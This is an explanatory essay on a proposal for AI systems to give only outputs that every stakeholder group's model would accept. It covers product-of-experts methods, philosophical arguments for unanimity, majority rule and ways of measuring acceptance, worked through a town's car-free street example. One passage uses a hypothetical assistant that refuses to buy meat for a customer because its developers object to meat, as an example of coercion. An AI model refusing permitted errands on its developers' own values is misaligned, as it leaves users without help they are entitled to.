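# Generating only outputs that every stakeholder's model would accept

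## The proposal, its background and a worked example

People with conflicting values often share a single AI system. One proposal is to represent each group's views with a stakeholder model, which can be a language model or a model that scores texts. The system then produces only outputs that every stakeholder model would accept. A stakeholder model accepts an output if it rates the output as tolerable to its group, even if the group would prefer something else. If no output gets enough agreement among the models, the system can abstain, meaning it gives no output.

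The proposal combines an old idea in moral and political philosophy, that what governs people should be acceptable to each of them, with a family of machine learning techniques. A designer can multiply the models' probabilities, score each output by the lowest value any model gives it, or allow only outputs that meet a threshold in every model.

A small example helps to keep these ideas apart. A town is considering whether to close its high street to cars, and its residents put the question to an AI system that serves all of them. Four answers are possible:

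- P: close the street.
- N: leave it open.
- T: close it at weekends as a trial, with a review afterwards.
- V: "all interests should be weighed".

The town has three groups. Group A strongly favours P, group B strongly favours N, and group C leans towards N with less conviction.

### Language models and how people tune them

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, by giving each possible next word a probability. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, a chatbot. In the book's example, the word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability .44 and "the" with probability .33. To write text, the system draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the opening and repeats the step with the longer text. After "all", the word "the" has probability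 .77, so the chance that the model continues the opening with "all the" is .44 × .77, or about .34. Strictly speaking, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Continuing the multiplication through the marker that ends a text gives the probability of the whole text. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings of symbols. The proposal depends on this definition because even models that write very differently assign probabilities to the same texts, and a designer can combine those probabilities text by text. A real model spreads its probability over infinitely many texts, but the high-street example assumes for simplicity that P, N, T and V are the only ones, so each model's four probabilities sum to one.

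A model trained only on web text can continue a passage plausibly but often fails to follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced another request, about gravity. Developers therefore train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, and then on preferences. In preference training, people (or another model) compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable.

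The usual form of this procedure ignores differences between people's preferences. If residents from group A mark P as the better answer and residents from group B mark N, the model learns from both sets of comparisons as though one inconsistent person had made them all. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) objects that fitting a model to the average preference treats human variation as noise. The paper also compares models, before and after this kind of tuning, with people's survey answers, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For one 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model, the distance from respondents in the United States rose from .37 before tuning to .53 after it. Nearly all the other models also moved further from people's answers, although GPT-3 moved closer on a personality questionnaire.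 These models are old, so the results are better evidence of a tendency in the method than of how any current system behaves.

### Three aims of pluralistic alignment, and a fourth

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that serve people with diverse values without reducing those values to a single set. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model could be pluralistically aligned.

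An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. If asked about the high street, the model would set out the arguments for closing it, for leaving it open and for a trial.

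A *steerably pluralistic* model faithfully adopts a particular perspective on request. A resident could ask for group B's view and get N along with B's reasons.

A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If half the town would say N, half of the model's answers are N.

Generating only what everyone accepts is a different aim, because a system can fully meet any of these three and still produce outputs that some group would not accept. The distributional model will sometimes recommend P to the town because some residents would. The steerable model will recommend it whenever someone asks for A's perspective. Every group may well accept a fair survey of the arguments, but an Overton-pluralistic answer has to contain P and N, whatever the groups think of them, and it need not settle on anything. Adding a group with views of its own also widens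 the range that an Overton-pluralistic answer has to cover, whereas it can only narrow the set of outputs that all groups accept.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026) make the same distinction in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work up to October 2026. They argue that a method may find one broadly acceptable response yet fail to represent the range and prevalence of people's preferences. Their classification includes the three aims of Sorensen and colleagues but has no category for acceptance by all. Of its 38 entries, 18 concern matching a distribution, 16 steering and 4 covering the range of views.

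The idea in the *Roadmap* closest to the proposal is the jury-pluralistic benchmark, a way of testing models. It represents each member of a "jury" as a separate function that scores every response, then combines the scores into one. It can average them or take the score of the least satisfied juror. Another version sets a threshold for each juror and counts how many jurors a response satisfies. This is close to requiring unanimous acceptance but weaker, because a response that nine in ten jurors accept scores highly, while the proposal would block it.

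### Giving each group a model

The proposal requires stakeholder models. There are two common ways to make one from a general language model, which is then called the reference model. In prompting, which takes fewer resources, the developer leaves the model unchanged and adds a description of the group to its input. In tuning, the developer trains the model further on texts that members of the group wrote or answers they gave.

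It is still unclear how well the results represent real groups. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) tested prompting on two small models, using questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of attitudes. Adding a demographic description to the prompt did not consistently bring the models' answers closer to those of American respondents, and for groups with few respondents it sometimes made the match noticeably worse. Stakeholder models are needed where people's opinions diverge substantially, but *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that such prompting works less well there than where judgements are fairly consistent.

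da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, help to explain what goes wrong. They compared models' answers with the World Values Survey on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust, for up to 687 narrow groups defined by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. One of their measures, accuracy, records how close a model's answers come to each group's own answers. Another, structure, records whether the pairs of groups that differ most in the survey are also the pairs that differ most in the model. Both scores run from 0 to 1. Across 164 combinations of model, question and way of eliciting answers, the median accuracy was about .83 and the median structure about .06. The models were roughly right about each group and almost entirely wrong about which groups disagreed.

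Tuning models on Mexican survey data did not fix this. It moved the centre of their answers for Mexico .038 closer to the centre of the survey, but a combined score for how well they represented the groups within Mexico fell slightly, by .010.

Structure is the property that matters for a system that looks for common ground. A set of models with good accuracy and poor structure could indicate that groups A and B both accept the weekend trial when residents of one group detest it, or could indicate a conflict that does not exist. The tests used demographic labels and national averages. A town might do better by tuning each model on judgements from the group's own members about the issue being decided, but these experiments do not show whether that would raise the structure score.

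### One model per community, without the intersection

An early system with a separate model for each community is *Modular Pluralism* (2024). Its developers took Mistral-7B, a small open model, and tuned six copies of it, each on a different body of news or social-media text from the political left, centre or right. When a question arrives, each community model writes a comment on it. A larger general model then uses the comments in one of three ways, which follow the three aims of Sorensen and colleagues:

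- To cover the range of views, the large model summarises all the comments in a single response.
- To adopt a chosen view, it selects the comment that best reflects that view and bases its response on it.
- To match a population, it produces a separate set of answer probabilities from each comment, and the system averages these with weights such as each community's share of the population.

With this design, as with the proposal, developers can add a community without retraining the large model. Adding a model tuned on texts about Asian or African cultures brought the system's answers closer to survey results from countries in those regions, by 5.2 per cent for Asia and 6.7 per cent for Africa on the Jensen–Shannon measure.

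None of the three modes takes the intersection, meaning the outputs on which the communities agree. The summary includes everything, the selection follows one community, and the weighted average lets a community's favourite through in proportion to its weight. The community models are not asked to approve the finished response either. When the developers checked how much of the comments survived into it, on average only 51.2 per cent of them showed up in at least one sentence, and about a third of the sentences had content that came from no community. Such additions are tolerable in a summary, but in a system that promised acceptance by all, they would be content that no group had agreed to. The later *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) replaces the community models with personas that another model generates, but it also summarises, selects or averages.

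### "And" against "or"

The weighted average is a mixture, which works like the word "or". Sampling from it amounts to picking one of the models at random and generating the text from that model, so an output needs a high probability from only one model. *Products of Experts* (Hinton, 1999) proposes an alternative that works like "and". It multiplies the probabilities that the models give to each output, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. An output then needs some support from every model, because a single probability near zero makes the whole product small.

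Hinton's purpose was not political; he wanted to model complicated data, such as images of faces, which have to satisfy many constraints at once. A mixture models such data badly because averaging distributions always makes them vaguer. In a product, each expert can handle just one constraint. For sentences, one expert could check that the tenses agree and another that the verb agrees in number with its subject, and only sentences that satisfied both would keep a high probability. He also described a slow but literal way to sample from the product, in which each expert generates an output independently and the process repeats until they all produce the same one.

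Chan and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2, an early language model. They prompted it with "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", then multiplied the two sets of probabilities. James Baldwin is a likely answer to the author prompt but an unlikely one to the physicist prompt, so he gets a low score in the product, though a mixture, which averages the probabilities, would still score him fairly high. Carl Sagan, who was both a scientist and a writer, scores high in the product.

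Multiplying models is easier in these cases than in politics, because one output can satisfy both models. A sentence can have perfect tenses and number agreement, and Sagan is a good answer to both prompts. In politics, group A's favourite answer and group B's exclude each other, so a product of stakeholder models has to put its probability on answers that the groups rank lower.

The high-street example shows this in numbers. Suppose that the three stakeholder models give the four answers these probabilities:

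| Answer | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: close the street | .70 | .01 | .04 |
| N: leave it open | .01 | .70 | .36 |
| T: weekend trial with a review | .19 | .14 | .30 |
| V: "all interests should be weighed" | .10 | .15 | .30 |

With equal weights, the mixture gives N the highest probability, about .36, which is the average of .01, .70 and .36. The product gives T the highest probability. Multiplying T's three probabilities, .19, .14 and .30, gives about .0080, while multiplying N's gives about .0025. After the products for all four answers are rescaled to sum to 1, T has a probability of .52.

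The weekend trial is no group's first choice, and B's model puts it slightly below V. It wins because all three models give it at least .14. N loses because group A's model gives it only .01. That value hardly lowers the average, to which B's model contributes .70, but in the product it cuts the other two groups' support for N to a hundredth.

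## The ethical case for requiring everyone's acceptance

In the high-street example, group A's model alone sank an answer that the other two groups liked. Whether group A should have that much influence is an ethical question. The argument that it should runs as follows:

1. An output that shapes many people's lives needs to be justifiable to each of them.
2. If each person's representative accepts an output, that shows it is justifiable to each person.
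3. So only outputs that every representative accepts are permissible.

As it stands, the conclusion does not follow. Under the second line, acceptance is enough to show that an output is justifiable, but the conclusion also requires that an output that is not accepted is not justifiable. An output might be justifiable to someone whose representative rejects it. A defender therefore has to make the stronger claim that representatives accept all and only the outputs that are justifiable to the people they represent. Most of the difficulties below come from that claim.

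### Theories of unanimity

The economic case starts with the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who proposed in 1896 that parliament vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and pass the package only with unanimous or nearly unanimous support. If a project is worth more than it costs, some division of the cost leaves every taxpayer better off, so failure to find one suggests that the project isn't worth its cost. Wicksell added that unless the existing distribution of property is just, consent to a tax doesn't show that the tax is just.

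In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared voting rules by weighing the harm people suffer from decisions others impose on them against the time and effort needed to reach a decision. The harm falls as a rule requires more people to agree, and reaches zero at unanimity. The time and effort rise with the number who must agree, and rise steeply close to unanimity, when each holdout can demand concessions. The best rule minimises the total of the two, and for most everyday decisions it requires less than unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock wanted unanimous consent for the constitution itself, because people choosing general rules do not yet know which side of later disputes they will be on.

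The effort of reaching agreement is still a serious obstacle. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, note that eliciting and coordinating people's preferences quickly becomes intractable as the number of people grows. Stakeholder models could reduce this effort, since a system can query three models in seconds while three groups of residents might negotiate for months. On Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, the easier it is to reach a decision, the closer the best rule is to unanimity. But the models help only if they represent the people well, and they don't remove the harm of ending up with no decision.

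John Rawls's argument in *Political Liberalism* (1993) is about legitimacy. Because people under free institutions go on disagreeing about religion, philosophy and morality, he looked for a conception of justice that holders of different doctrines could each endorse for their own moral reasons. He called such agreement an overlapping consensus. It need not include everyone. As *Artificial Persons* (2026) sets out, Rawls sought agreement among reasonable doctrines, which do "not reject the essentials of a democratic regime". He built his conception from ideas in democratic culture and then asked whether reasonable people could endorse it, rather than surveying existing doctrines and striking a balance between them. Multiplying the probabilities of existing groups' models is closer to the balancing he rejected.

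T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), extended the demand for justification from the state to all dealings between people. He held that an act is permissible if principles that no one could reasonably reject would allow it. Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, list his three restrictions on objections: they must be personal, individual and generic. A resident may object that closing the street would stop her driving her disabled father to the chemist. She may not object that a street without cars is bad in itself, add up the small irritations of a thousand drivers, or rely on a taste peculiar to her. Her objection must then hold up against other people's objections to the alternatives.

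Gerald Gaus's version, in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), is the closest to the proposal. In it, a moral rule has authority over people only if each of them has sufficient reason, by their own values, to endorse it. Their reasons can differ, and the rule need not be anyone's favourite, because each person compares it with having no rule on the matter. Acceptance by a stakeholder's model works in a similar way, since groups A and B can both rank the weekend trial above getting no answer. However, Gaus asked what people would endorse after a respectable amount of good reasoning, which may differ from what they say now.

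Wicksell applied unanimity to particular decisions, while the others applied it to constitutions, principles or rules. The difference matters because a town could unanimously accept a rule that majority votes settle street closures, and then individual closures would not need everyone's acceptance. A defender can reply that an AI system's answers work rather like rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values the company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, says that many people send Claude the same message, so its choices of response are "more like policies than individual choices". This reply works for questions that thousands of people ask, but it is weaker for one town's question about one street.

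### Which outputs need this justification

Rawls's argument was limited to citizens who, in the words *Artificial Persons* quotes, hold "final political and coercive power over one another". An AI system's answer has no such power by itself, so the first premise needs an argument connecting AI answers to that kind of power.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes an argument based on social media. Companies that moderate content are private, but the public experiences their power as something like a government's. The article defines legitimacy as the governed public's recognition that a power is justified, and warns that systems which improve without gaining that recognition risk a political and social backlash. This is a good practical reason to want wide acceptance, but weaker support for the moral case for requiring it, since a public can recognise an unjust power as justified or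 resent a just one.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) considers the moral claim in terms of coercion. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its developers object to meat, the developers are using the assistant to limit what the customer can do. Whether this is coercion depends on the customer's alternatives. A customer who can easily use another assistant or go to the shop is no more coerced than someone whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. But if the assistant has become the standard way to shop, the customer has no easy alternative.

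On this account the premise holds for systems that people cannot avoid. Residents can ignore the high-street system if it is one adviser among several, but not if the council adopts its answers automatically. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that keeping several differently aligned AI systems available could prevent coercion without any agreement on values. That would work for shopping but not for the high street, which has to be open or closed to everyone at once. The case for unanimity is strongest for shared decisions of this kind.

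### Actual, predicted and reasonable acceptance

The argument for unanimity draws on actual, predicted and reasonable acceptance. Acceptance is actual if a resident reads the answer recommending a weekend trial and says that she can live with it. It is predicted if a stakeholder model predicts that people like her would say so. It is reasonable if she would accept the answer were she well informed and looking for terms that others could accept too.

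Actual acceptance can change what is permissible. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a town that bans noise after 10 pm. If all the neighbours agree to a New Year's Eve party, their agreement justifies an exception. A prediction that they would agree is only evidence, and does not give the hosts the neighbours' permission. Ronald Dworkin made a similar objection to Rawls's early work, that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

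Another weakness of predicted acceptance is that the premise concerns each person, while a stakeholder model represents a group. The model may accept an output that a fifth of the group could not tolerate. It may also be wrong about the group or, as da Silva and colleagues found, about which groups disagree.

Even actual acceptance does not prove that an output is justifiable. Scanlon based his test on what people could reasonably reject partly because a self-sacrificing person may accept a burden she would be entitled to refuse. A group used to being ignored may also settle for little, and a model trained on its members' answers would accept outputs that give them just as little.

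### Hard cases

Suppose a fourth group joins the system and would accept a weekend trial only if the street market gave no stalls to immigrants. That group's model would reject an answer that treats all traders equally, so the system could not give it. The philosophers avoid this result by giving some rejections less force than others. Rawls would exclude a doctrine that denies equal citizenship from the consensus. Scanlon would compare the bigot's discomfort with what the excluded traders stand to lose and find the bigot's objection much weaker. Gaus has less room to dismiss the bigot, because in his theory people judge rules by their own values. But the bigot would at least have to compare equal treatment with having no rule, which would leave him unprotected too.

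Strict unanimity can favor the bigot even though the immigrants' model blocks his discriminatory plan. Blocking both plans leaves the present arrangement in place, and if the market already excludes immigrants, that is what he wanted.

Requiring everyone's acceptance can also exclude accurate information. Suppose that sales in the shops rose during an earlier closure, and that group B's model rejects every answer that mentions it. Rejecting the figures doesn't make them wrong, and leaving them out deprives the other residents of information they need. Rawls allowed public reasoning to rely on the uncontroversial conclusions of science, which protects settled findings from a veto but not findings that have become political. Askell and colleagues want people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, and want it to stay accurate on politically sensitive topics. They regard deliberately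 vague answers given "to avoid controversy or to placate people" as a breach of honesty.

Defenders of this requirement should probably apply it only to recommendations and value judgements, and judge factual claims by the evidence. The two can't always be separated cleanly, because a selection of true statements can mislead. A group may therefore have a fair complaint about what an output emphasizes even when its figures are correct.

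The requirement also leaves out people who have no model. Closing the high street could send its traffic through a neighbouring village, and all three groups in the town might happily accept that. Requiring unanimity among the people represented can even make such plans more likely, because shifting a burden onto outsiders is an easy way to satisfy everyone inside. The town can add a model for the village, but young children and future residents have given no answers to train one on, so someone else has to decide what they would accept.

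### Who decides which rejections are reasonable

A model that predicts a group's judgements cannot settle this. If members of the bigoted group would reject the equal-treatment answer, an accurate model of them will reject it too. A probability of .01 doesn't include the reason for the rejection, so it can't be used to distinguish prejudice from a serious grievance. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues more generally that people's preferences are evidence for alignment but "not its final standard", and that alignment needs some procedure for "distinguishing legitimate pluralism from preventable harm".

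The developers could supply that procedure by listing grounds for rejection that do not count, such as hostility to an ethnic group, and requiring each model to give reasons. They would then hold much of the power that unanimity was meant to share out. A more promising approach is to train each stakeholder model on the judgements that members give after hearing the evidence and the other groups' arguments, because developers can still compare the model with real people. They have less to compare it with as they idealise those judgements further beyond any discussion that has taken place.

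If the groups vote on what counts as reasonable, the bigot will vote against any definition that excludes him. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem, because a democratic procedure relies on values such as equality and inclusion, which some of the people affected may reject. If the definition needs acceptance only from reasonable people, the test is circular. The philosopher David Estlund pointed out in 1998 that many closed groups could each call themselves the reasonable ones and pass their own test. A defender therefore has to claim that one definition is correct whether or not everyone accepts it.

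This does not defeat the proposal, since every rule for collective decisions needs a starting point that it cannot itself supply, but developers who require unanimity must still make value judgements. Steingrüber and Baum also doubt that agreement alone would produce enough norms to regulate an AI system, because people with deep disagreements may share only a "lowest common normative denominator", and adding anything to it brings back the threat of coercion. They favour combining expert judgement with public participation.

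### Majority rule and the size of gains and losses

The obvious alternative to requiring everyone's acceptance is majority rule. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only method that always gives a result (possibly a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and breaks a tie when one person changes their mind. A unanimity rule that declares a tie until everyone agrees meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. If the town is split over closure, one more resident supporting it makes no difference unless that resident was the last opponent.

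In 1969, the political scientist Douglas Rae considered voting rules from an individual's point of view. Majority rule is best for a voter who wants to be on the losing side as rarely as possible, if she does not know what proposals will come up and is as likely to oppose each one as to favour it.

A case with three voters, each independently as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, shows how much this depends on treating all losses alike. Under majority rule, a voter loses when both of the others disagree with her, which happens a quarter of the time. Half of those losses impose a proposal she opposed, and half block one she wanted. If a proposal needs all three votes, nobody can impose one on her, but the probability that she favours a proposal and at least one other voter blocks it is 1/2 × 3/4, or 3/8. If an imposed proposal is *w* times as bad for her as a blocked one, her expected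 loss is (*w* + 1)/8 under majority rule and 3/8 under unanimity. Unanimity is better for her only if *w* is greater than 2.

Buchanan and Tullock's concern about imposed burdens amounts to the claim that *w* is sometimes large. That seems plausible when a public system makes a contested moral statement in everyone's name, but much less plausible when someone asks about medicine or safety, where getting no answer can be the worse outcome.

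Rae's result also assumes that each voter wins some votes and loses others. If groups B and C outvote group A on every question, A has little reason to accept a rule that works well for an average voter. And May's theorem covers only two options, while a language model can produce any number of texts, so majorities can prefer text X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The high-street example avoids this problem because, if the groups rank the answers by their models' probabilities, leaving the street open beats each of the others by two groups to one.

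But group C only slightly prefers leaving the street open (.36) over the weekend trial (.30), whereas group A gives leaving it open .01 and the trial .19. If these numbers reflect how strongly the groups feel, majority rule lets a mild preference override a strong objection. A rule that weighs gains and losses would not, and here it might well choose the trial, as unanimity does.

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues argue that keeping only the conclusions every party accepts is often "too conservative" for moral decisions. In one example, a self-driving car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and get scratched. The owner has an objection to swerving, so a strict test of agreement may support neither action, though swerving is obviously right. Their own method gives each objection a numerical strength and follows the stronger one. In their worked example, a home assistant must decide whether to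 tell a smoker's partner about a cigarette the smoker had in secret. The smoker's privacy scores 3 and the partner's autonomy scores 2, so the partner's objection is counted but the assistant still keeps quiet.

A defender can answer that acceptance requires only that people could live with an outcome, as the owner of a scratched car surely could. This answer works for minor losses, but not when avoiding a far worse loss means imposing a serious one, as when saving lives would close someone's business. Wicksell proposed compensating the losers. A text can offer something similar by combining a proposal with concessions, as the weekend trial does with its review, although no compensation would make some losses acceptable to the people who bear them.

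Objections can be weighed one against another without being added up. In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician at a television station is trapped against electrical equipment and in pain, and freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match that a great many people are watching. Adding up enough small disappointments could justify leaving him there, but no single viewer's complaint is as strong as his. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues follow Scanlon and ignore the number of objections on each side. They concede that the link between their scores and reasonable rejection is still informal, and they expect designers to set many of the scores, which again raises the question of who judges what is reasonable.

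### Resource-rational contractualism

Levine and colleagues accept that real agreement is usually too expensive, and propose that AI systems approximate it. The ideal is the agreement that the people affected would reach with unlimited time and information. They suggest measuring it by multiplying each person's gain over what would happen without cooperation:

Δ*u*₁(*x*) × Δ*u*₂(*x*) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*x*)

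Here *x* is an arrangement and Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*) is person *i*'s gain from it. Gains of 3, 3 and 3 score 27, while gains of 8, 1 and 0 score 0, although both sets add up to 9. An arrangement that leaves one person with no gain therefore scores 0. The formula makes sense only for arrangements that leave nobody worse off, because two losses multiplied together would count as a benefit.

The system can apply a familiar rule, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, simulate a negotiation, or bring in the people themselves. To save effort, it picks the method with the highest expected score after subtracting a penalty for the effort the method takes. A familiar rule is good enough for a routine case, and a simulated negotiation is worth the extra effort when the case is unusual or the stakes are high.

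This theory differs from Scanlon's, as Levine and colleagues acknowledge. They define the ideal by mutual benefit, though they think much of their account would still hold if they used reasonable rejection instead. The choice matters to people with little bargaining power, because someone who would do badly without an agreement may gain even from very poor terms. Rawls objected to bargaining theories of justice because they reward whoever can make the stronger threat.

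Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 240 situations that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody can reach. In the 120 easy cases, following the usual rule and simulating a negotiation lead to the same answer. In the 120 hard cases, everyone benefits only if the agent breaks the rule. Models prompted to follow rules used little computation but had low accuracy on the hard cases. Models prompted to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both sets but used the most computation. When prompted to choose a method first, models mostly used rules for the easy cases and negotiation for the hard ones. The smallest model, o4-mini, gained the most from this prompt.

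The researchers wrote the cases and decided the right answers themselves, using mutual benefit as the standard. The results therefore show that models can reason this way, but not whether the people affected would accept the outcome. The hard cases are also easier than real-life ones, because breaking the rule benefits even the person it protects.

Models may also need to be told to reason from contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements for mutual advantage. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) examined GPT-5 and two open models for signs of five ethical theories, including this one. In 621 cases that the study classed as stable, no model reasoned from contractarianism alone. When told to use only that theory, the models complied in 94.2 per cent of responses.

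### What Anthropic says it aims for

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, by Askell and colleagues, contains a similar but less demanding aim. It aims for Claude's ethics to be neutral between philosophical positions as far as neutrality makes sense. Where full neutrality is unavailable or undesirable, it aims for "value judgments that wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". Feeling reasonably comfortable with a judgement is close to accepting it, but "wide swaths" are not everyone, so a judgement could meet this aim even if a small group firmly rejected it. A passage on concentrations of power similarly asks Claude to consider whether an action is "likely to be endorsed by most relevant stakeholders", which also doesn't give any single group a veto.

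## What it means for a model to accept an output

The ethical case is about what people can accept, but a language model supplies only probabilities. A designer has to choose a measure of acceptance based on these probabilities, and different measures allow different outputs. There are four main candidates. In the formulas, *y* is a text of *m* tokens, *p*ᵢ is the stakeholder model of group *i*, and *p*₀ is the reference model.

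- The probability of the text, multiplied up token by token: *p*ᵢ(*y*) = *p*ᵢ(*y*₁) × *p*ᵢ(*y*₂ | *y*₁) × … × *p*ᵢ(*y*ₘ | *y*₁ … *y*ₘ₋₁).
- The average log-probability per token: log *p*ᵢ(*y*) / *m*.
- The log-probability relative to the reference model: log *p*ᵢ(*y*) − log *p*₀(*y*).
- A separate approval score *s*ᵢ(*y*) with a threshold τᵢ: the model accepts the text if *s*ᵢ(*y*) ≥ τᵢ.

Taking logarithms turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, and it is closer to zero for more probable texts.

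### Probability and its average

The probability of a text depends heavily on its length. If a model gives every token a probability of one half, a 20-token answer has a probability of about one in a million and a 40-token answer about one in a trillion. A fixed probability threshold would accept short answers and reject long ones, regardless of content.

How likely a model is to produce a text also depends on the wording, so a text can be unlikely even if the group would welcome it. Nearly everyone in group B might be pleased with "Close the street at weekends, but let people drive to the chemist", yet B's model would almost never produce that exact sentence, because there are so many other ways to say the same thing.

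A deeper problem is that probability measures how likely people are to say something, rather than whether they could live with it. Few opponents of closure would propose a weekend trial, even if most of them would put up with one. A model trained on their posts may also give a high probability to things they write without endorsing, such as the other side's slogan quoted in mockery. In the high-street example, group B's model gives the trial a probability of .14, which is consistent with either grudging tolerance or fury.

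Averaging over tokens removes most of the effect of length, but it also makes a strong objection to a short passage hard to detect. Suppose a 200-token answer averages −1 per token, and someone replaces ten of its tokens with a remark that group B detests, which B's model scores at −6 per token. The total falls by 50, so the text becomes far less probable, but the average only drops from −1 to −1.25. A harmless answer in slightly unusual words could easily score lower. Adding predictable filler would also raise the average without making the remark more acceptable.

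### Comparison with the reference model

The third measure subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the stakeholder model's, so a phrase doesn't score higher just for being common. Suppose the reference model gives the four high-street answers the probabilities in the second column below. The other columns show each stakeholder model's probability divided by the reference model's. A ratio above 1, which has a positive logarithm, means that the stakeholder model gives the answer a higher probability than the reference model does.

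| Answer | Reference model | Ratio for A | Ratio for B | Ratio for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: close the street | .30 | 2.3 | .03 | .13 |
| N: leave it open | .20 | .05 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| T: weekend trial with a review | .05 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| V: "all interests should be weighed" | .45 | .22 | .33 | .67 |

The trial is now the only answer that all three models make more likely than the reference model does. B's model gave the vague answer a slightly higher raw probability than the trial because the reference model already gave the vague answer a high probability.

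But the ratio measures what sets a group apart, not what it tolerates. A threshold of 1 would block V because all three models lower its probability, even though perhaps nobody in the town would mind it. The ratio also doesn't measure strength of preference. Group A strongly favours closing the street, yet its ratio is higher for the trial. Even if A's model were certain to answer P, its ratio for P would be only 1/.30, or about 3.3.

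This measure is also sensitive to wording. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a separate scorer built on the same language model. The researchers trained small models to rank four handwritten responses that agreed with a statement above four that disagreed. Both kinds of scorer ranked the original responses perfectly. When the responses were reworded, the separate scorer still made no errors, but the ratio ranked only about 2 per cent of the pairs correctly, far worse than guessing. Training had raised the probability of particular tokens, which can lower the probability of other words with the same meaning. A stakeholder model with this fault might reject "closing the street" and accept "removing through traffic". In broader tests on chat data, separate scorers were again more accurate on paraphrases and translations,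 though the ratio did as well or better when the subject changed, for instance to mathematics.

Another of their experiments supports using the ratio. They trained a model to distinguish routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start from routes that don't. Using the ratio, the model ranked 99.3 per cent of new pairs correctly, but it never generated a valid route. A ratio can therefore identify an answer that the model would almost never write, which a test of acceptance needs to do.

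### Approval scores

The separate scorer in these experiments converts the language model's internal representation of a text into a single number. Developers usually train such scorers on comparisons, by minimising −log σ(*s*(*y*⁺) − *s*(*y*⁻)), where *y*⁺ is the response people chose, *y*⁻ is the one they rejected, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change its value. A scorer trained only on comparisons can therefore learn that group B prefers an open street to a trial, but not whether B would find the trial acceptable.

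Another way to measure acceptance is to ask members of the group whether they could live with each text, then train the scorer to predict the share who say yes. A threshold then has a plain meaning, such as acceptance by two thirds of the group. This measure is the closest to acceptance as the proposal defines it. It is also the most expensive, since it needs new judgements from real people, who must answer honestly. Someone still has to choose the threshold.

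An easier method is to prompt a model to estimate the share, but a model's stated estimates can conflict with its probabilities. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) prompted three models to answer World Values Survey questions as members of national groups. They compared the percentages each model stated in words with the probabilities it gave to the answer options. The two methods gave different top answers on 37 per cent of the questions. Both identified the real group's most popular answer about equally well, but the stated percentages came much closer to the real spread of opinion, whereas the probabilities were concentrated on one or two options.

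That concentration is a serious problem for a system that looks for common ground. If a group's model puts nearly all its probability on the most popular answer, every other answer gets very little, and multiplying the models' probabilities or taking the lowest one treats this as an objection. Some of those objections would exist only because the model is overconfident, even though nobody in the group objects.

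### Blair and Larson's tests of prompted models

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, tested the second measure on data from 42 people who had each written an opinion on abortion and then rated five statements about it from 1 to 5. For each person, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, a prompt to paraphrase the written opinion. They then calculated the average log-probability per token of each of the five statements, as if it were the paraphrase, and checked whether the person had given higher ratings to the statements that scored higher.

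Blair and Larson repeated the test with only the last quarter, half or three quarters of each opinion. The rank correlation between scores and ratings rose as the model received more of the opinion, but they call it "still somewhat low" even with the full text. The rise suggests that the model used what people wrote and that longer statements or interviews might raise the correlation further. Its low level is a reason not to let such a score block an output.

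The task may explain some of the weakness. A good paraphrase restates a person's view, but people can also agree with statements that make points they left out. In addition, the ratings recorded agreement, which is more demanding than tolerance, so they don't show which statements people would tolerate without agreeing.

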